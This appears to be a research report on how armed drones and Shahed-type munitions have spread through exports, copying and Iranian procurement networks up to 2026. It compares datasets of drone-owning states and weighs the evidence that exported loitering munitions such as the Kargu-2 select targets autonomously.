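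Iran hides its own purchases behind intermediaries. In the Reuters investigation *Iran’s hidden web of military agencies is slipping hardware past the US*, Finch, Michael and colleagues (2026) identified more than 5,000 agencies that shared the defence ministry's address in Tehran. The agencies worked through frontmen and foreign shell companies, which paid with the proceeds of illicit oil sales. The network imported at least $2 billion worth of hardware, explosives and heavy trucks between January 2025 and autumn 2026, despite sanctions and an American naval blockade. Much of what one of the largest importers received was recorded as coming from China, Russia and Germany. The $2 billion figure covers missile programmes as well as drones, so it does not show how many drones Iran could build.

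### War damage and Iran's ability to export

Israeli and American strikes between 2024 and 2026 hit more than 20 sites in Iran's drone industry, along with its suppliers and some of the universities that helped design the weapons. The heaviest attacks came in 2026 and stopped in April, though American strikes on other targets resumed that summer. Lamson estimates that Iran could still assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from components it had finished before the war. Iran would have to rebuild its industry to make new ones in quantity or to make better ones.

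Official claims are a poor guide to Iran's drone production. American and Israeli officials said Iran could no longer produce missiles or drones, while an Iranian official said in July 2026 that drone capacity had tripled, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran boasts tripled drone production as faction reportedly opposes US deal*. Lamson thinks Iranian statements about continued production are probably bluster or refer to assembly from existing parts.

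Iran's exports have probably fallen sharply in 2026, though no reliable count exists yet. Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles and needs to replace them, and the blockade makes shipments riskier. The Houthis can keep assembling drones from parts they already have, but they depend on Iran for more parts.

The attacks on Iran's drone industry barely affected Russia, whose drone launches peaked in April 2026, the month the attacks ended. Drones may now also be going from Russia to Iran. After earlier Israeli strikes, David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, suggested to CNN that Russia could send Iran improved Shaheds to copy, according to NDTV's *Russia Builds Shahed-136 Drones Independently, Tensions With Iran Rise*. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* reported in 2026 that Russia had begun re-exporting drones to Iran.

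### When the design travels

Other states have copied the Shahed without any agreement with Iran. China showed the similar Feilong-300D at an air show in 2024. The United States developed the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), which costs about $35,000 each, and first used it in combat in its 2026 campaign against Iran. North Korea may also copy the Shahed. Ukrainian military intelligence said in November 2025 that Russia planned to bring 12,000 North Korean workers to Alabuga. CSIS could not confirm what they would do there, but thought it more likely than not that North Korean drone engineers had already visited.

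This kind of spread differs from the trade in armed drones such as the TB2, whose owners still depend on the seller after delivery and which outsiders can count. Russia stopped depending on Iran for the drone once Russian factories could replace the Iranian parts, and the states that copied it never depended on Iran. Refusing an export licence does not stop such spread, and a database of transfers may not record it.

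The design alone is not enough for mass production. Iran helped both Tajikistan and Russia set up factories, but only Russia is known to have reached mass production. It had money, large buildings that were nearly finished, access to Chinese suppliers and a war that gave its engineers constant feedback. CSIS doubts that even the United States can modify drones as quickly as Russia, because American programmes usually rely on one main contractor and require formal approval for changes. Many states could copy the drone, but far fewer could build thousands a month and keep adapting them.

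Russia's factories could also supply states that lack a drone industry. CSIS expects Russia to keep the Yelabuga plant after the war, both to export drones and to supply its own forces. Buyers could then get a drone that is faster and harder to jam than those Iran sold in 2022, and Iran would have little say in who received it.

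## How many states had armed drones by 2026, and what the counts leave out

In November 2026, 54 states operated armed medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones, according to Drone Wars UK, and half of them got their first ones from Turkey. Only three states had armed drones before 2011. Other datasets rank Israel, China or the United States first in the drone trade because they count different things. A count of owners also does not show how many can use their drones in combat.

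### Why the datasets name different leaders

| Dataset | Years | What it counts | Leading supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 1995 – September 2023 | 633 transfers of military drones of any size | United States and Israel; Turkey for armed drones |
| SIPRI | 2001–2023 | 294 transfers of military drones, armed and unarmed, without loitering munitions | Israel (34%) |
| Horowitz and colleagues | 1994–2019 | States that sought or obtained armed drones | China (11 of 18 new owners) |
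| Drone Wars UK | To November 2026 | States that operate armed MALE drones | Turkey (27 of 48 importers) |
| *Military Africa* | 1980–2026 | 1,959 drones of all sizes in 34 African states | China (30%) |

Israel ranks first in SIPRI's records, with 101 transfers to Turkey's 42. Most of what Israel sold was unarmed, and the records start 17 years before Turkey won its first export order for the TB2. If all the Turkish transfers date from 2018 or later, Turkey averaged about seven a year, while Israel averaged between four and five over the whole period.

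CNAS gives Turkey a much larger share when it looks at armed drones alone. Between 2018 and September 2023, China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65% of the sales, China 26% and the United States 8%, or about 45, 18 and 6. These shares cover only the three countries' sales, so they leave out Iran. Starting the count in 2018 also raises Turkey's share. Over the whole CNAS period Turkey made 47 armed transfers and China 34, so the count from 2018 leaves out two Turkish transfers and about 16 Chinese ones. Turkey's share of the two countries' combined total is 58% over the full period and 71% since 2018.

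The full CNAS dataset is more than twice the size of SIPRI's and includes small drones and loitering munitions, gifts, leases and onward supply, and non-state recipients. The United States and Israel lead on that basis, according to charts in the newsletter post *Droning On* (not Fuhrmann and Horowitz's article of the same title). Aid to Ukraine partly explains this. About 40% of all the transfers went to Europe, and the post attributes a 2022 peak to Ukraine. It also attributes the 2023 fall to Ukraine, but the data stop on 1 September that year, which alone would produce a fall.

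Secrecy affects all these figures. According to the newsletter, 633 transfers is unlikely to be the true total, since governments keep such deals confidential by default. Israel does not officially admit that the drones it exports can carry weapons, so datasets of armed drones may rank it too low.

The African dataset, which Small Wars Journal summarises, counts individual aircraft. China supplied 587, Israel 325, Turkey 291 and the United States 247. The dataset mixes small and large aircraft, so the ranking is a poor guide to firepower. Turkey ranks third, but its TB2 is the most widespread model on the continent, with 143 aircraft in 11 countries. More than half of the drones in the dataset arrived between 2020 and 2026. CNAS counts deals instead of aircraft and found the same surge, from an average of about two transfers a year in Africa until 2019 to nearly 13 a year after that.

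The number of states that own armed drones is the best guide to how the weapons reached new states, because each state counts once however many aircraft it buys. Horowitz and colleagues and Drone Wars UK both count this way. They name different leading exporters mainly because one series stops in 2019, before most of Turkey's sales.

### Owners by year

No single source covers the whole period, so the table joins two. The join falls between 2019 and 2021.

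| Date | States with armed drones | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 3 | Horowitz and colleagues |
| End of 2019 | 18 (or 21) | Horowitz and colleagues |
| Start of 2021 | 20 | Drone Wars UK |
| May 2022 | 26 | Drone Wars UK |
| March 2023 | 34 | Drone Wars UK |
| End of 2023 | 43 | Drone Wars UK |
| March 2025 | 48 | Drone Wars UK |
| November 2026 | 54 | Drone Wars UK |

The figure for 2019 is uncertain because Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz have published two versions of it. Their *Foreign Affairs* article, which Majalla reprinted, adds 18 new owners to the original three, for a total of 21. But their 2022 paper, *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, gives the total as 18. The Drone Wars data fit the lower number better. They list 20 owners at the start of 2021, and at least three of those (Azerbaijan, Russia and Serbia) got their drones during 2020,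 which leaves 17 or fewer at the end of 2019. If 18 is the right total, only 15 states were new after 2010, and 11 of them, nearly three quarters, were China's customers.

Definitions affect the counts as much as errors do. *Unarmed and Dangerous* (March 2020), from the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College, found that only 12 of the 95 countries with active military drone inventories had armed drones. *Drone Databook Update* (Gettinger, 2020), published the same month, raised the number of countries with active inventories to 102, of which 35 had drones in the heaviest weight class, which includes the Reaper. Even by the highest count of armed owners, at least 14 of those 35 had heavy drones without weapons. Some of them, including Italy and Spain, later became armed owners by adding weapons to Reapers they already flew.

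The dates are uncertain for a similar reason. In March 2025 Drone Wars UK listed the Netherlands among the states that had armed their Reapers, but the Dutch defence ministry confirmed only in August 2026 that the aircraft were flying with weapons. The group's counts for past years also change. Its 2018 report named 12 states that had deployed armed drones, while its *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) implies 14 owners by the end of 2018. Any row is probably off by two or three states, too few to account for the rise from 20 to 54 in six years.

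That rise has slowed: the number of owners grew by nearly eight a year from 2021 to 2023 and by fewer than four a year since. Drone Wars UK's *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* offers three possible reasons: Baykar may lack the capacity to fill orders as fast as before, most states that want and can afford the aircraft may already have them, or buyers may be waiting to see how useful one-way attack drones are.

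The first reason looks the weakest. Baykar could already build more than 200 TB2s a year in 2022, and new owners place small orders: three aircraft each for Albania and the Maldives, six each for Kenya and Croatia, and 18 for Romania. Repeat customers and the larger Akıncı could still crowd out new owners. Some direct evidence supports saturation. At least two states have signed contracts that they seem unable to pay for, and Angola, which ordered Turkish drones in 2023, is still waiting because of its financial difficulties. Of the eight states that Drone Wars UK considers close to ownership, Canada, Denmark and India have ordered American aircraft that should arrive in 2028 or 2029. The total will probably keep rising slowly, whether or not the slowdown marks the top of an S-shaped diffusion curve.

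### Who supplied the first-time acquirers

The table sorts the 54 entries on the November 2026 list by where each state got its first armed drones.

| First source | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 27 | Albania, Azerbaijan, Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Chad, Croatia, Djibouti, Kenya, Kosovo, Kuwait, Kyrgyzstan, Libya, Malaysia, Maldives, Mali, Morocco, Niger, Poland, Qatar, Romania, Rwanda, Somalia, Togo, Tunisia, Turkmenistan, Ukraine, Uzbekistan |
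| China | 12 | Algeria, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Indonesia, Iraq, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, United Arab Emirates |
| United States | 6 | Belgium, Britain, France, Italy, Netherlands, Spain |
| Israel | 1 | Germany |
| Own industry | 6 | China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Turkey, United States |
| Several suppliers at about the same time | 2 | Ethiopia, Sudan |

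A few of these placements are judgement calls. Uzbekistan revealed Turkish and Chinese drones on the same day in 2023, and the main evidence for Libya is the presence of both Turkish and Chinese drones at a base that Khalifa Haftar's forces control. Algeria's first armed drone was a local version of an Emirati design, and Pakistan's seems to derive from a Chinese one. Moving all four would leave Turkey with 25 first-time customers and China with between 10 and 12.

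Turkey quickly replaced China as the main supplier to states acquiring their first armed drones. Eleven states became owners between 2013 and 2018, and nine of them bought from China. Eleven more followed in the next three years, six buying from Turkey and three from China. After May 2022, Turkey supplied 21 of the 28 new owners, while China's only clear new customer was the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

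Eight states that already had armed drones also bought Turkish ones, which brings Turkey's customers on the list to 35. Baykar alone claims 37 customers, even though at least three of the 35 (Chad, Malaysia and Tunisia) appear to have bought only from another Turkish company. Some of Baykar's contracts have presumably not led to deliveries yet, and others may be with states whose drones outsiders have not spotted.

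Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* (2024) counted 22 states that had acquired armed drones since the start of 2021. Twelve were in an armed conflict, and another seven were repressive or had tense relations with a neighbour. A seller can lose customers by supplying their rivals. Serbia planned to buy TB2s but angrily cancelled the deal after Turkey delivered some to Kosovo, and in September 2026 it opened a plant to assemble Israeli drones instead.

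### Owning drones and being able to use them

The same list gives a rough idea of which states can use their armed drones. About 22 of the 54 entries describe strikes that the state's own forces seem to have carried out. For another five (Chad, Egypt, Libya, Rwanda and Somalia), governments dispute the reports or somebody else may have flown the aircraft. The remaining 27 entries record no strike. That is weak evidence that those states couldn't carry one out, because Poland, Italy and Malaysia have had no war in which to use their drones. But several owners clearly have less capability than their place on the list suggests.

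Counts of owners include states whose fleets are grounded. Jordan is still one of the 54, though it has reportedly withdrawn its CH-4Bs from service. Rumours that a Libyan militia had bought the unwanted drones were never confirmed. Iraq could use its CH-4s for several years, until crashes and maintenance problems grounded almost all of them, a change that doesn't appear in a yearly count of owners.

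Other states seem to have bought their drones for show. Turkmenistan displayed three TB2s at parades in 2021 and 2022, and there is no public evidence that they are operational. Drone Wars UK says much the same of Kazakhstan's Wing Loongs and, with less confidence, of Kyrgyzstan's TB2s. But a state that first shows its drones at a parade may still use them later. Djibouti first showed its two TB2s at its Independence Day parade in June 2022. In February 2025 its army confirmed a drone strike on insurgents near the Ethiopian border, and a local human rights organisation reported another on the Ethiopian side in January 2026.

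In a third group, the drones work but the crews may be foreign. Haftar's forces in eastern Libya are not known to have the expertise to fly the Chinese and Turkish drones at their base, so contractors probably fly them. Somalia's interior minister said in September 2022 that Turkish drones were being used against the Islamist group al-Shabaab, but the defence minister denied it three months later. When UN investigators wrote to Turkey about an apparent breach of sanctions, Turkey replied that it had given the Somali authorities no armed drones and that those in Mogadishu were at a Turkish base, for its own use against terrorism. On that account Somalia owned none in 2023, although it has been on the list since March of that year. Turkey has since delivered two Akıncıs there. Azerbaijan ordered its TB2s in June 2020 and was using them in combat by the autumn, so quickly that Turkish contractors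 may have operated them.

Foreign crews make it harder to distinguish states that have armed drones from states that can use them on their own. A government that hires such crews can strike its enemies at once, but it cannot continue if the supplier's government calls the crews home.

When a buyer wants its own people in charge of the drones, the time it takes to put them into service varies considerably. Ukraine received its first TB2s in spring 2019 and declared them operational two years later. Niger received six in May 2022, before it had trained its pilots or finished a base. Burkina Faso received five in April and May 2022, and by August its army admitted that air strikes had killed at least 30 civilians. Victims' families said drones had carried out the strikes.

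### Gilli and Gilli's case that drone warfare would spread slowly

In 2016 the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that observers worried about the spread of drones were counting the wrong thing. They published the full argument in *Security Studies* and restated it that May in "Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown" in The Diplomat. More than 80 countries already had military drones of some kind, but Gilli and Gilli compared this count to counting trains in the early 20th century without looking at the length of the railways.

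Gilli and Gilli argued that armed drones are hard both to build and to use. A maker has to go through many failures before a drone is reliable, and France, with one of the most advanced arms industries in the world, gave up after about 15 years and bought Reapers. A state that obtains good drones cannot fly them much beyond 100 km without communications satellites and advanced command centres. It also needs trained people and a doctrine, which take time to develop. Human error contributed to about 40% of American drone accidents even after millions of flying hours. The drones are also easy to shoot down, so they are useful only against an enemy that has no air defences or has lost them. Gilli and Gilli concluded that drone warfare was unlikely to spread quickly, that only the richest and most advanced countries would field drones that could change the global distribution of military power,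 and that drones in poorer countries would not promote regional instability.

Building armed drones has proved hard. Only six of the 54 states with armed drones started with ones made by their own industry, and there have been further failures since 2016. Indonesia cancelled its armed drone in 2022 after at least seven years of work, and India ended its main programme in early 2024 after more than a decade. Two of Taiwan's prototypes crashed.

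Gilli and Gilli wrote that Turkey had not managed to produce its own version of the Predator and was trying to buy the Reaper. By the most common account, the Turkish army had received its first six TB2s two months earlier, and it was using them against the PKK by September. This error matters more than the others because if most states fail to build a drone, but one more succeeds and sells to anybody, the failures barely slow the spread. Gilli and Gilli treated each country as having to learn to build drones for itself.

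The infrastructure proved easier to buy than expected. Turkish companies sell much of it with the aircraft, and the seller or a contractor can provide crews until the buyer's own are ready. Many buyers did not need satellites, since their enemies were insurgents within a few hundred kilometres of an airfield. Buyers that do need a satellite link can now get one with the aircraft. Chad's Turkish Ankas have what look like satellite antennas, which would let them cover the far north of the country from the capital.

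Intelligence about whom to strike is harder for exporters to supply. Most African armies lack the special forces, intercepted communications and satellite images that American crews rely on, according to *The Myth of the Gamechanger* (Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, 2025), a study for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs. Mali's army made 21 drone strikes in the year to September 2023 and 48 in the next. Deaths and injuries nearly doubled to 318, and about 60% of the victims were reportedly civilians. After two years with the TB2, the authorities had reported killing one important enemy leader. Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery* counts at least 943 civilians killed in 50 incidents in six African states between November 2021 and November 2024. These armies could plainly fly the aircraft and hit what they aimed at. Gilli and Gilli's point about organisation and experience holds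 in a narrower form. The armies know too little about their targets, which makes their strikes indiscriminate more than it makes them rare.

The record on drones' vulnerability is mixed. Gilli and Gilli mentioned rifle fire as a sufficient defence, which may be true against small drones. But MALE drones normally fly too high even for shoulder-fired missiles, as Kurtz and colleagues point out, and insurgents seldom have anything better. The TB2, however, lost most of its value against Russia once proper air defences were in place, much as Gilli and Gilli predicted.

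Later events have gone against Gilli and Gilli's prediction about regional conflict. They observed that only the United States, Britain and Russia had carried out drone strikes beyond their own borders, and considered interstate drone wars not viable in the near future. By early 2024, Drone Wars UK counted 12 states that had struck targets in other countries. Azerbaijan, which is neither very rich nor technologically advanced, relied on drones in its 2020 victory over Armenia. It attacked Armenia's air defences first, which met Gilli and Gilli's condition for using drones at all, but it did so with equipment bought from two foreign sellers, and the outcome changed the regional balance of power. How much the drones contributed to the victory is still unsettled.

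Their claim about the global balance has held up, since no state has become a leading military power by buying armed drones. Within Africa, Kurtz and colleagues expect drones to give a clear strategic advantage only against an enemy that has no drones, cannot shoot them down, fights in the open and has little terrain to hide in. They found that these conditions rarely coincide. Brendon Cannon, who has studied drone use in sub-Saharan wars, concludes in allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* that drones offer tactical advantages but rarely bring victory.

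Schwartz and colleagues compared terrorism in states before and after they got armed drones, using data for 2001 to 2019, and found significant reductions. But states tend to buy drones when attacks are at their worst, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. The data also end before most African governments bought their drones.

Gilli and Gilli thus predicted fairly well what armed drones can achieve, but poorly who would have them and how soon. They still hold their view of what drones can achieve. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), written after the Karabakh war, treats drones as another stage in a long contest between aircraft that hide and defences that find them.

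### Weapons and owners outside the lists

Drone Wars UK's count leaves out loitering munitions and one-way attack drones. Russia is one of the 54 states listed because it has a reusable armed drone, the Orion, and its entry would be the same whether it launched 6,000 Shahed-type drones a month or none. The list also omits Tajikistan, where Iran opened a drone factory, and Hezbollah and the Houthis, which are not states.

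Non-state groups have taken up drones faster than governments have. According to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, the number of states using drones in conflict rose from 16 to 40 between 2018 and 2023, while the number of non-state groups that had made at least one drone attack rose from 6 to 91. Both counts cover drones of any kind, including commercial ones with an explosive attached. Over the same years, recorded strikes grew nearly twelvefold, to 4,957, and deaths rose 168%, to just over 3,000. Deaths per strike fell from about 2.7 to 0.6, probably because a much larger share of strikes used small drones.

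The owner lists are an even poorer guide to autonomous weapons. They leave out the Harpy's buyers, because the Harpy is a loitering munition. India and South Korea bought it years ago, but in November 2026 Drone Wars UK still classed them as only close to operating armed drones.

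## 2020–2026: Autonomous functions appear in exported weapons

Several companies now advertise loitering munitions and small drones that they say can find or attack targets without human control. For most of these claims, the only evidence is a company brochure or video. The best-known report of autonomous use in combat, involving Turkish Kargu-2 munitions in Libya in 2020, remains unconfirmed.

### Four steps of evidence

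| Step | What outsiders have | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brochure claim | The seller advertises the function | It may not work, or "autonomous" may describe only navigation |
| Public test | The seller or a government shows the weapon doing it | They choose the range, the targets and the footage |
| Delivery | A buyer has the weapon | The exported version may lack the function |
| Confirmed use | Independent evidence that software chose a target in combat | One success gives little idea of reliability |

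The scale must be applied to the autonomous function separately from the weapon, because an army may have fired a munition many times with a person choosing every target. Israel's Harpy is the easy case, because any state that received the original model also received autonomous target selection. Newer products usually have a camera, a data link and an operator, and their entries in the two right-hand columns of the next table differ.

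| Product | Seller's country | The weapon itself | Choosing its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Israel | Delivery | Delivery |
| Kargu-2 | Turkey | Confirmed use | Public test; use in Libya alleged |
| Alpagu | Turkey | Public test; export contract | No test; it tracks a target |
| Blowfish A2 and A3 | China | On sale | Brochure claim, ambiguous |
| Hero series | Israel | Delivery | No test; it locks on to a target |
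| BLAZE-25 | Pakistan | Shown at an arms fair | Inference by the press |
| SIRBAI swarm | United Arab Emirates | Shown at an arms fair | Brochure claim |
| ALMA with Scaleout software | Sweden | Public test | Public test |

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Turkish state-owned defence company STM makes the Kargu-2, a quadcopter that dives onto its target with an explosive charge. The model now on sale weighs 7.7 kg with its warhead, flies for about half an hour and reaches 10 km.

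On 27 March 2020 Libya's prime minister announced an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces outside Tripoli. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, includes a passage about the offensive that the UN's panel of experts on Libya wrote a year later. The panel wrote that armed drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator, which the panel called in effect a "fire, forget and find" capability.

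This does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose a target, because terminal guidance alone also works without a data link. The word "find" suggests more than terminal guidance, but the panel also wrote that the weapons had "remotely engaged" the convoys and soldiers, which suggests human operators. As IntelliNews' *Turkey 'possibly behind world's first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone'* pointed out, the panel also did not establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence vehicles, though the technology site The Verge took it to mean his soldiers.

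Analysts disagreed about how to interpret the passage. Zachary Kallenborn, an American specialist in drone warfare, thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning had picked targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but saw no proof that it had. He noted that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it was hard to say which weapon had caused which casualties. In 2022 the news site Editorji reported that a Kargu had attacked a soldier without any command, a detail missing from the panel's description of the offensive.

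STM denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack until the drone strikes, according to The EurAsian Times. He said the software only navigates and tells people, animals and vehicles apart. But The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reported that STM had also claimed the Kargu used machine learning to select and engage targets.

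*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), is about as skeptical of arms makers' boasts about artificial intelligence as of denials by those who misuse such weapons. It supposes that the Kargu-2s could pick out moving objects, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not prioritize targets or apply the laws of war. There is good evidence that Kargu-2s flew in Libya, but the claim that they chose their own targets comes from investigators who had access to the conflict and gave very little technical detail.

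### Turkish exports after Libya

The controversy does not seem to have hurt sales. Güleryüz said in 2022 that at least 20 countries were interested in the Kargu. In June 2025 the Turkish press reported that STM had completed a second export, according to *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards. STM has since signed a contract to supply the Kargu and the smaller Alpagu to an unnamed European member of NATO. Yaylali reports in *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* that the company will mount both on armoured vehicles and connect them to the buyer's command software.

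In July 2025, STM released its strongest demonstration of autonomy, footage of six Kargus attacking as a swarm (a group of drones that share data and divide up the work). According to STM (2025), the six flew in formation, detected a mock vehicle and a group of dummy personnel, and then split up without instruction. Three drones with armour-piercing warheads dived on the vehicle, and three with anti-personnel warheads dived on the dummies. STM says its software matches each type of warhead to a type of target and that every drone can make its own decisions without a central command unit.

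STM's product page, *KARGU*, gives a different impression. It states that the strike is "fully performed by the operator", in line with the principle of keeping a person in the loop, but it also describes a swarm that recognises objects and sets priorities among targets. The two descriptions are compatible if an operator approves the swarm's plan before the drones dive. A person would then still authorise the attack, but the software would have found the targets and decided which drone hits which. STM's account of the test does not mention such approval. Because the company staged and filmed the attack itself, the footage is better evidence that the function exists than that it would work against real soldiers trying to hide.

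The evidence that the Alpagu is an autonomous weapon is weaker. STM successfully tested this fixed-wing munition, which weighs under 2 kg, in June 2021. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, counted it among autonomous weapons with artificial intelligence in *The Alpagu Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). But the test showed that it could hit a target accurately, which it could also do if a person had picked the target. STM advertises AI target tracking, and tracking a marked target is terminal guidance.

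### The Chinese helicopter drones

In November 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes (official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). Breaking Defense (2019) reported that he stressed the word "advertised". In a later speech, summarised by US Indo-Pacific Command, he again said that the makers "claim" the drones can conduct such strikes. Newspapers often dropped this qualification and reported that China was exporting killer robots.

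Esper did not name a product, as FlightGlobal noted, but journalists took him to mean the Blowfish, a small helicopter drone made by the Chinese company Ziyan. According to Defense One's *SecDef* (2019), Ziyan advertised the Blowfish A3, which carries a machine gun, as autonomously performing "fixed-point timing detection, fixed-range reconnaissance, and targeted precision strikes". That could mean that the drone looks for targets and shoots them, or that it flies to a preset place at a preset time while an operator does the shooting. The English is too poor to tell which is meant, so the brochure is weak evidence that the drone finds and shoots targets itself.

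The evidence for sales is not much better. Greg Allen, an official at the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote in February 2019 that Ziyan was negotiating to sell the earlier Blowfish A2 to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. *ZIYAN Secures 10-Year Strategic Partnership for Middle East Operations* (Hannam, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Ziyan made an Emirati company, AxisNova, responsible for the Blowfish's technical support, after-sales service and regional operations in the Middle East for ten years. The length of the agreement means Ziyan probably has customers there or expects to find some, but the announcement named none.

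Chinese officials and executives have promoted autonomy. Madhavan's study of Chinese exports notes that China's national AI plan lists autonomous systems among its four core technologies. In 2018 an executive at Norinco, one of China's largest arms makers, predicted that people would no longer fight on battlefields, perhaps as early as 2025, but many infantry were still fighting on Ukraine's front line that year.

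### Other sellers

Israel's newer products mostly stop at terminal guidance. *UAVs* (2026), a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), reports that the Hero loitering munitions, which the Israeli company UVision has exported successfully, can lock on to a target and track it. Another Israeli company, Axon Vision, sells software that recognises targets automatically and follows several objects at once. It has signed contracts to supply an unnamed maker of loitering munitions. A buyer could therefore get a munition with target recognition without dealing with the company that wrote the software.

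Pakistan showed a 25 kg loitering munition, the BLAZE-25, at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in 2025. It can fly 75 km, but its data link reaches only 10 km when it is used for surveillance. This gap shows that the weapon can fly unsupervised, but not how it finds its target. Defence Blog's *Pakistan unveils new kamikaze drone at IDEX 2025* inferred from the gap that it must target autonomously, but a basic Shahed-136 also flies far beyond any radio link, to preset coordinates.

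In 2026 SIRBAI, a new company in Abu Dhabi, presented what it called the Middle East's first autonomous drone swarm driven by artificial intelligence, according to BriefGlance's *UAE Unveils AI Drone Swarm, Shifting Middle East Defense Landscape*. Press reports had credited Israel with flying networked swarms over Gaza in 2021 to look for rocket launchers, though IISS describes the details as scant. India has demonstrated a swarm of 75 drones that could reportedly strike soldiers and vehicles autonomously. In another demonstration, a single operator controlled more than 200 drones. Swarms have thus been tested publicly several times, but Ukrainian officials told IISS that they did not expect autonomous swarms in combat soon because of software and hardware problems.

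The clearest test of a single drone took place in January 2026 on a range in Sweden. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. The Ukrainian site InternetUA gives more detail in *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026). The aircraft was BAE Systems' ALMA, running software from Scaleout Systems. People set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout and did not intervene.

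In this test, a small aircraft selected a vehicle as its target autonomously, as both the ICRC and the Pentagon define autonomous target selection. A vehicle in snow is presumably easier to recognise than one under trees or in a village, and the test does not establish an error rate. BAE's press release about the event did not mention the strike, so companies evidently do not always advertise autonomy when they have it.

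### Why the airframe gives nothing away

With all of these weapons, an observer cannot tell by watching whether a pilot or the software selected the target. As Kallenborn put it, a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". A witness on the ground sees a quadcopter dive in either case. Video from the drone shows a box around a truck, which either a pilot or the software may have drawn.

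Wreckage provides only limited evidence of whether a weapon chose its own target. The Iranian-made Shahed that Ukrainian analysts examined in 2025 contained an Nvidia computer for processing images, which is good evidence that it could analyse what its camera saw. But such a computer can be used to navigate, to stay locked on a marked target or to choose one. Investigators would need the software to tell these uses apart, and even then the crew might have switched the relevant function off. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* describes autonomy in the Kargu-2 and two Russian munitions as optional for the user. Investigators would need mission logs or the crew's testimony to know whether it was used, and the army that fired the weapon controls both.

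The weapon can also change after delivery. STM has developed an add-on pod and software that let the Kargu make its final dive where jamming blocks satellite navigation. In July 2025 STM (2025) announced that it had field-tested the drone with a seeker that detects radio signals, which it describes as continuously upgradable to suit the customer. For now the seeker finds the transmitter and the operator steers the drone to it with the camera. If an update let the drone attack whatever transmitter it found, the Kargu would resemble a small Harpy. The Harpy attacks radars, but STM lists drone pilots' handheld controllers among the transmitters its seeker can detect.

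Even a seller's truthful statement about a drone's autonomous functions can be relied on only until the next software update. A maker could also deliver a version without autonomous attack and later offer that function to selected customers as a file.

### Why buyers want autonomy and sellers advertise it

Jamming is the most pressing reason to give drones autonomous functions. In Ukraine, according to IISS, both armies operate jammers at scale, from portable sets carried by infantry to systems on vehicles and aircraft, and satellite navigation is often unavailable near the front. Designers on one side may counter a new technique from the other within days. A drone that can finish its attack alone avoids much of this contest. Terminal guidance is enough when the pilot can get the drone close to the target and mark it before the link fails. If the jamming starts earlier, the drone has to find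 the target without help, which is an argument for autonomous target selection. One alternative is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits where it can go.

The second constraint is a shortage of people. A small drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to CSIS, so armies would like a single operator to manage many weapons. The shortage may get worse. Andreas Urbanski, a former Airbus and Google employee whose argument Vision of Humanity summarises, thinks that shrinking populations and recruiting difficulties will push governments towards machines. He cites China, whose population is projected to fall by 250 million by 2050, and Germany, which struggles to find volunteers. Small states with few trained pilots face this problem sooner, and they are the customers that Turkey and China have served best.

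The National Interest cites lower cost and greater speed as further advantages of autonomy. An army that doesn't need a pilot for each drone can afford more drones, perhaps enough to overwhelm an expensive air-defence system, and software can move from detection to attack faster than a person can. These advantages are still largely theoretical for exported weapons. A swarm reduces staffing only if it needs fewer technicians, data specialists and people to prepare the drones than the number of pilots it replaces.

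Autonomy helps sellers stand out in a crowded market of similar quadcopters. They can easily claim it in a brochure, and a buyer will struggle to check the claim before a war. But a company that wants European customers also has reason to promise human control, which probably explains why STM advertises both, letting each customer focus on the claim it prefers.

### What holds buyers back

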